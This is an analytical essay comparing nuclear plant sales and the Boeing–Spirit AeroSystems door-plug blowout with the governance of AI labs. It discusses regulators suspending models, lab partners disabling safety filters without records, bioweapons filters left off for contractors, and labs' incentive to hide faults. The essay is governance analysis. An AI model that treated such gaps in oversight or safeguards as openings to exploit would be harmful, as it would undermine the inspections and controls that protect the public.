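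The way a plant earns money may matter more than who owns it. From 1988, the utility that owned California's Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed price for each unit of electricity the plant produced. Output then rose substantially, although the plant still belonged to an integrated company. Similar schemes in other states had mixed results. But the Diablo Canyon example makes it hard to credit separation alone for gains at plants that changed both owner and source of income.

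### Weaknesses in the evidence

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of Hausman's analysis after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. They looked at initiating events, which they define as unplanned emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller and less certain effect from the sales than Hausman had. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to the issues they raised in *Comment*.

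This result casts some doubt on the claim that sales improved safety, at least for emergency shutdowns. It also doesn't support the original fear that merchant owners would let safety decline. But because these events are so rare, a statistically insignificant result can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

The sold plants had also performed worse than the others before the sales. Ten reactors had shutdowns lasting a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of them were later sold. Some would probably have recovered under any owner. Nearly all states sold either all their reactors or none, which reduces this problem because buyers could not simply pick the plants with the most room for improvement.

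Consolidation is another possible explanation. A utility with one reactor may need outside contractors to refuel it about every 18 months, whereas a company with ten can keep a trained team and move it from plant to plant. The company can also apply lessons from a fault at one plant to the rest. In a preliminary draft, Davis and Wolfram (2011) found that consolidation explained little of the gain in output. Consolidation might explain more of any gain in safety, since specialists could be especially good at recognising unusual faults.

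Results from other countries suggest that local conditions matter too. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended Davis and Wolfram's analysis to nuclear plants around the world and found that the effects of electricity reform on reliability varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

None of these studies could measure the risk that matters most, a catastrophic accident, because such accidents are too rare. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, puts the worldwide rate of the events it covers at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year. At that rate, 48 plants would have about one event in ten years. If the sales had doubled the risk, the plants would have had about two, and nobody could tell that difference from chance.

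Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small faults are also less likely to have a disaster. That is plausible, but a company can be good at preventing incidents and bad at containing them. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but the pattern of losses among the most severe ones did not change significantly. Preventing more incidents would then reduce disasters in proportion, but each remaining incident would be as likely as before to become a disaster.

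Hausman also warns that her results may not hold for a plant that is about to close, because its owner has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs. A plant can spend years in this position. In September 2015 the regulator moved Entergy's Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to Column 4, the worst rating at which a plant may keep running. A month later Entergy decided to close it, but planned to run it until May 2019, according to a company filing reproduced in *Synthetic Data-Driven Prompt Tuning for Financial QA over Tables and Documents* (2025). The decision came after the bad rating, so it did not cause the original problems, but it gave Entergy less reason to invest in the plant over the more than three and a half years it had left to run.

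### Shared inspectors and insurers

The sold and unsold plants shared a technology and a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut any of them down. Hausman's explanation depends on this power, because an owner has less to fear from an unsafe plant if nobody can shut it down. She doubts that her results would hold under weaker regulation. She also thinks operators' own financial interest would never make them careful enough, because their liability for a catastrophe is limited.

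Nuclear companies also inspected one another's plants. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. That December, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, gives each a confidential grade and spreads good practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how companies came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", since an accident at one plant could ruin them all. INPO mostly relies on peer pressure, but it once brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the NRC.

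INPO's inspections also affect what plants pay for insurance. In 1980 the industry founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures. A plant must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's findings influence the premium. Careless operators would therefore face the same inspectors and could expect to pay more, whether they were merchant generators or utilities.

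Plant operators created a mutual insurer and an effective inspection system only after Three Mile Island, even though they already had liability cover from another insurer. A 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act had also made all of them contribute after any accident too large for one plant's policy. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers work better than ordinary ones. That may be right, but INPO, NEIL and the shock of the accident all came within about a year, so it is hard to tell which of them improved safety.

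Wolak and Taylor also credit INPO with much of the industry's success in managing risk, but they are less reassured by the reforms than Hausman is. They warn that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between public safety and profit, and that safety regulation may need to change as a result.

Because every plant had the same regulator, inspectors and insurer, Hausman's comparison can't show how ownership would affect safety without them. Strict oversight keeps any owner from falling far below a minimum standard, so good and bad owners differ less. Ownership could therefore have a small effect on safety at American reactors but a large one in an industry with weak oversight, and that large effect could favour either kind of owner.

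### Which of these conditions AI labs have

AI labs have some legal duties to disclose risks, but no American agency licenses or inspects them as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does nuclear plants. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the government can interrupt a lab's sales, but the government had no established system for deciding when a model is unsafe.

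The leading labs have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Labs would have to let rivals' experts examine their systems, and competition law limits what they can agree on. Utilities had an easier start because each had its own territory when they founded INPO and little reason to fear losing customers to another member.

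Existing insurance policies also exclude many catastrophes and cap what they pay for the rest, as found by Trout, who works for a company that insures AI. The most that one company can insure commercially is about $20 billion. In 2025 Trout expected a bill of that size to bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception. In September 2026 Anthropic held more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments. For the richest labs, an insurer's inspections would now be more useful than its payouts.

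Trout wants the government to require catastrophe insurance, ideally from a mutual insurer that the leading developers own. The plan would ban "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up only to cover itself. Otherwise, Alphabet could insure Google DeepMind internally while a smaller lab had to satisfy outside inspectors. The ban would put labs owned by a cloud provider and labs tied to one under the same scrutiny, as was the case for reactors that utilities sold and those they kept. Trout's employer could gain from such a rule, though it did not fund the research.

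The biggest difference is what a failure costs the company. A reactor's safety systems shut it down after many kinds of fault, and its owner immediately starts losing money. An AI model can keep earning money while it harms people who never bought it. A criminal pays the same fee as any other customer. Anthropic's service also kept running while contractors used its models without bioweapons filters.

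A regulator could make serious failures costly in the same way, by suspending the model involved. If a model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a ten-day suspension would cost about $0.9 billion. A comparable loss would matter less to Alphabet, because most of its income comes from older businesses. In this respect a tied lab resembles a merchant generator, and an owned lab resembles a reactor inside a large utility. But a lab that expects to lose sales when it reports a fault has a reason to hide the fault or put off looking for it, so the threat would work only if inspectors could find faults without the lab's reports.

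## Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems

After Boeing sold its main fuselage factory in 2005, Boeing and the buyer still had to build each airplane together, whereas the buyer of an American utility's reactor took over the whole plant. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The events that led to the accident began with a fault in a fuselage from the supplier, but the bolts went missing in Boeing's own factory.

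### The sale of the Wichita plant

In February 2005 Boeing announced that it would sell its commercial airplane plants in Kansas and Oklahoma to Onex, a Canadian company (Boeing, 2005). Boeing got about $900 million in cash and passed on some liabilities. FlightGlobal put the total value at $1.2 billion (*Acquisition of Wichita division by Onex will see Canadian firm set up*). Onex's new company, later named Spirit AeroSystems, became the only supplier of the structures the plants already made, including 737 fuselages.

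Boeing wanted to focus on design and final assembly. Alan Mulally, who ran its commercial airplane business, said that "Boeing will benefit from lower procurement costs" and that the plants could now win other customers, according to American Machinist's *Boeing Sells Wichita/Tulsa Division*. The supply agreements were meant to give Boeing continuing savings, so Spirit was under pressure from the start to keep its costs down.

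Spirit remained dependent on its former owner. In an early annual report, Spirit said Boeing provided about 85% of its revenue and Airbus 11%. When Boeing planned to buy it back, Boeing's share was still roughly 60%, and the 737 alone brought in nearly half of Spirit's revenue, according to Morningstar's *Spirit AeroSystems Holdings Inc*. A supplier in this position can't easily refuse its main customer's prices or schedule. Boeing couldn't easily drop Spirit either, because it had no other source of 737 fuselages.

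Boeing also decided how fast both companies worked. It built about 52 of the airplanes a month before 2018, fewer than 10 at the lowest point of the pandemic, and 30 to 38 before the accident. Swings of that size make it hard for a supplier to keep experienced workers. When Spirit ran short of money, Boeing came under pressure too. Spirit told investors that Boeing agreed in October 2023 to pay more for work on its 787, and that the deal also removed a potential claim over fittings for the 737's tail fin. In its filing for 2024, Spirit still listed the possibility that it might not stay in business among its risks.

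### A door plug without bolts

Some 737s have an opening for an extra emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. The opening is filled by a panel called a door plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Twelve fittings keep the plug from moving outward, but they release it if it slides far enough upward. Four bolts keep it from sliding up, and either of the two lower ones would have been enough by itself.

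On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 lost its left door plug about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The airline had received the airplane about three months earlier, and the plug had gradually moved upward during previous flights.

In its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, traced what happened to the bolts.

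| Date in 2023 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Spirit, Wichita | Spirit closes the plug with all four bolts in place |
| September 1 | Boeing, Renton | Boeing finds five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug |
| September 6 | Boeing, Renton | Spirit's contractors record the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's inspectors find them only painted over |
| September 11 | Boeing, Renton | Boeing rejects Spirit's view that the damage is acceptable |
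| September 18 | Boeing, Renton | Boeing staff open the plug so that Spirit can replace the rivets |
| September 19 | Boeing, Renton | An unidentified worker closes the plug without the bolts |
| September 20 | Boeing, Renton | A Boeing inspector approves the paperwork for the rivet repair |

The rivets were Spirit's responsibility. One of its suppliers, Quik Tek, had installed them, and Spirit kept 26 contractors at Renton to repair such faults. Spirit later explained the false record by saying that a mechanic had confused two airplanes. Boeing's inspectors caught the error, so the customer's check on its supplier worked. But workers did not open the plug until 17 days after the faulty rivets were discovered. In that time the airplane moved from the first stations on the assembly line to the last, and workers fitted insulation, wall panels and seats around the unfinished area.

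Only Boeing's staff were allowed to open the plug, and Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which lists the steps for putting a part back and the inspections it then needs. Nobody did, although someone had written in the tracking system the day before that a record should be created first if the job needed it. Without the record, the person who closed the plug had no instruction to refit the bolts, and inspectors had no instruction to look for them. The inspector who approved the repair on September 20 checked that others had signed for each step and did not look at the airplane.

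The Renton factory rarely opened plugs. From the start of 2022 until this airplane arrived, it recorded doing so on only six airplanes, about one in a hundred of those it built. The only member of the door team experienced enough to open one was on leave on both days, and nobody from the team was working when the plug was put back. Boeing's instructions for removals were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than requirements. The factory had also lost many experienced workers. The share of the 737 programme's employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25% and 30% by the time of the investigation.

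The NTSB blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had contributed. It made eight new recommendations to Boeing, 11 to the FAA and none to Spirit. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the failings "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA", according to its summary, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

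### Would one owner have prevented it?

If the rivets had been sound, nobody would have needed to open the plug. Ownership could have mattered here because Spirit had to do the repair and would have avoided the work if Boeing had accepted the damage. A single company would have had less reason to argue over the repair. It might also have inspected the frame more carefully in Wichita, where the repair would have been easier.

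But buying Spirit would not have made Boeing the owner of Quik Tek or changed the removal instructions, the training or the shifts at Renton. Boeing had revised the removal instructions 11 times in ten years, and between 2018 and 2023 they came up in 16 cases that Boeing reported to the FAA or the FAA raised with Boeing. The bolts went missing between one group of workers and another inside the Renton factory, where Boeing set the rules.

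The accident doesn't make a good case for outsourcing either. Spirit had fitted the bolts correctly, and inspectors at Boeing, a separate company, had caught its bad rivets. But before the accident, Spirit had sent Boeing fuselages with faults it had missed, which led it to begin a quality programme in the third quarter of 2023. Separation also limited what each company could see. Spirit's staff couldn't access the system in which Boeing's managers discussed opening the plug. Access might not have helped, since Boeing's own staff could read the note about the removal record and still didn't create the record.

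Boeing held the production certificate, so it was legally responsible for making sure that the whole airplane matched the approved design, including the parts its suppliers made. The FAA audited Spirit's plants to test Boeing's control over them. At Renton, FAA inspectors recorded 68 possible violations in the year to September 2023, but did not cite the removal instructions in any of them. Making one company answerable for the final product is probably necessary, but here neither Boeing nor the FAA fixed a problem both knew about.

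Airlines inspected nearly 170 other 737-9s after the accident and found the bolts in place on all of them, so the accident is poor evidence of how often such failures happen. Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, still doubted that Boeing's systems could have caught this type of error, even if workers had documented the removal and refitted the bolts on this airplane.

### Boeing buys Spirit back

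Boeing agreed to buy Spirit in June 2024 and completed the purchase on December 8, 2025. It paid $4.7 billion, or $8.3 billion including debt, according to Knobbe Martens' *Boeing Completes Acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems with IP Divestiture*. Boeing (2025) said the deal underscored its "commitment to aviation safety and airplane quality" and would make production and supplies more stable. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing, Airbus Complete Deal to Split Spirit Aerosystems Assets* (2025) described Boeing as taking back a key part of its supply chain while it worked to restore quality standards. Spirit's finances gave Boeing another reason to buy, because Boeing could not build 737s if Spirit, the only supplier of their fuselages, failed.

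Boeing made some of the obvious safety improvements before it owned Spirit. After the accident, it added inspections in Spirit's factory and required approval of each fuselage before shipment. The two companies also began jointly accepting finished fuselages so that less unfinished work would reach Renton. In Renton, Boeing stopped moving airplanes to the next station with critical work unfinished unless staff had assessed the risk and planned for it. Oil companies had similarly started inspecting the tankers they hired instead of buying them all. Boeing was such an important customer that it could probably have demanded the checks at Spirit years earlier.

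The purchase has cost more than Boeing expected. Boeing has raised its estimate of costs on customer contracts inherited from Spirit by $455 million, or 43%, according to the German trade report *Boeing rechnet mit deutlich höheren Kosten für Spirit-Übernahme*. Insider Monkey's *Boeing (BA)’s $8.4 Billion Supplier Buyback Keeps Turning Up New Costs* cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Boeing had found hundreds of millions of dollars in further liabilities. These figures don't show whether the fuselages have improved. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, sees a financial and cultural turnaround "gaining steam", in the words of Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*, though he is assessing his own company.

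Boeing's internal measures would be better evidence. The company tracks the hours spent correcting faults that reach final assembly from suppliers and its own parts plants, and the jobs still unfinished when an airplane leaves the factory. If both fell after December 2025, and by more than the 2024 inspections had already reduced them, the purchase would be part of the reason. FAA findings at Wichita would be a check on these measures, because Boeing chose them itself.

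Airbus took over other parts of Spirit in the same deal, and its experience suggests that a new owner can't quickly fix a factory. According to *Sektion 15 bremst A350-Hochlauf weiter aus* (2026), a fuselage section linked to Spirit was still holding Airbus A350 production to little more than four a month in November 2026, though that is evidence about output rather than safety. J. Todd Inman, another NTSB board member, warned before the Boeing purchase closed that Boeing had to bring Spirit into its safety management plans. Boeing also had work to do on its own safety management, since none of the 15 production staff, managers and contractors interviewed about safety management systems could explain what one was.

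### When a partner finishes the model

A lab is in a position like Spirit's when a larger partner turns the lab's model into a product, as Microsoft did with Bing. The partner may add instructions, connect the model to other software, train it further or change its filters. Users then get a product that differs from the model the lab tested.

If a partner's engineers turn off a filter for a week to investigate a fault and don't record the change, the product could launch without the filter, even though the lab's tests and the partner's earlier tests went well. A single company can make a similar mistake, as Anthropic did when it left its bioweapons filters off for contractors. Google DeepMind faces a similar risk when another Google team builds a product on Gemini.

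The company that makes the last change should therefore test the finished product, and the lab should be able to test it too, because it knows the model's weaknesses best. They also need a shared record of every change to a safeguard, and each change should block the launch until someone has tested the safeguard again. This is difficult on a service such as Amazon's Bedrock, where the lab can't inspect the host's copy of the model.

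Records help only if people create them, and Boeing and Spirit have designed a door plug that depends less on paperwork. Workers can't install the wall panels unless two extra locks are engaged, and any bolts they remove stay hanging in view on cords. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the new design in 2026. A cloud provider could similarly build its software so that a model wouldn't run without its required filters. Engineers can change an AI product many times a day, so an automatic check would be more dependable than a form.

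The right to stop a release is harder to share. A lab can refuse to hand over a model, but after handing it over, the lab needs a contractual right to make its partner suspend the product. The partner may resist granting this right because the lab could threaten to use it in a dispute over money. Supplier disputes can be very expensive. One with a Florida company had held up Boeing's 777 freighters for nearly two months by October 2026, at a cost of about $6.5 million a day, according to KIRO 7's *Supplier dispute stalls Boeing production, costing company $6.5M a day* (2026). A partner might more readily accept a right limited to safety failures defined in advance, with an outside expert to settle disagreements while the product stayed offline.
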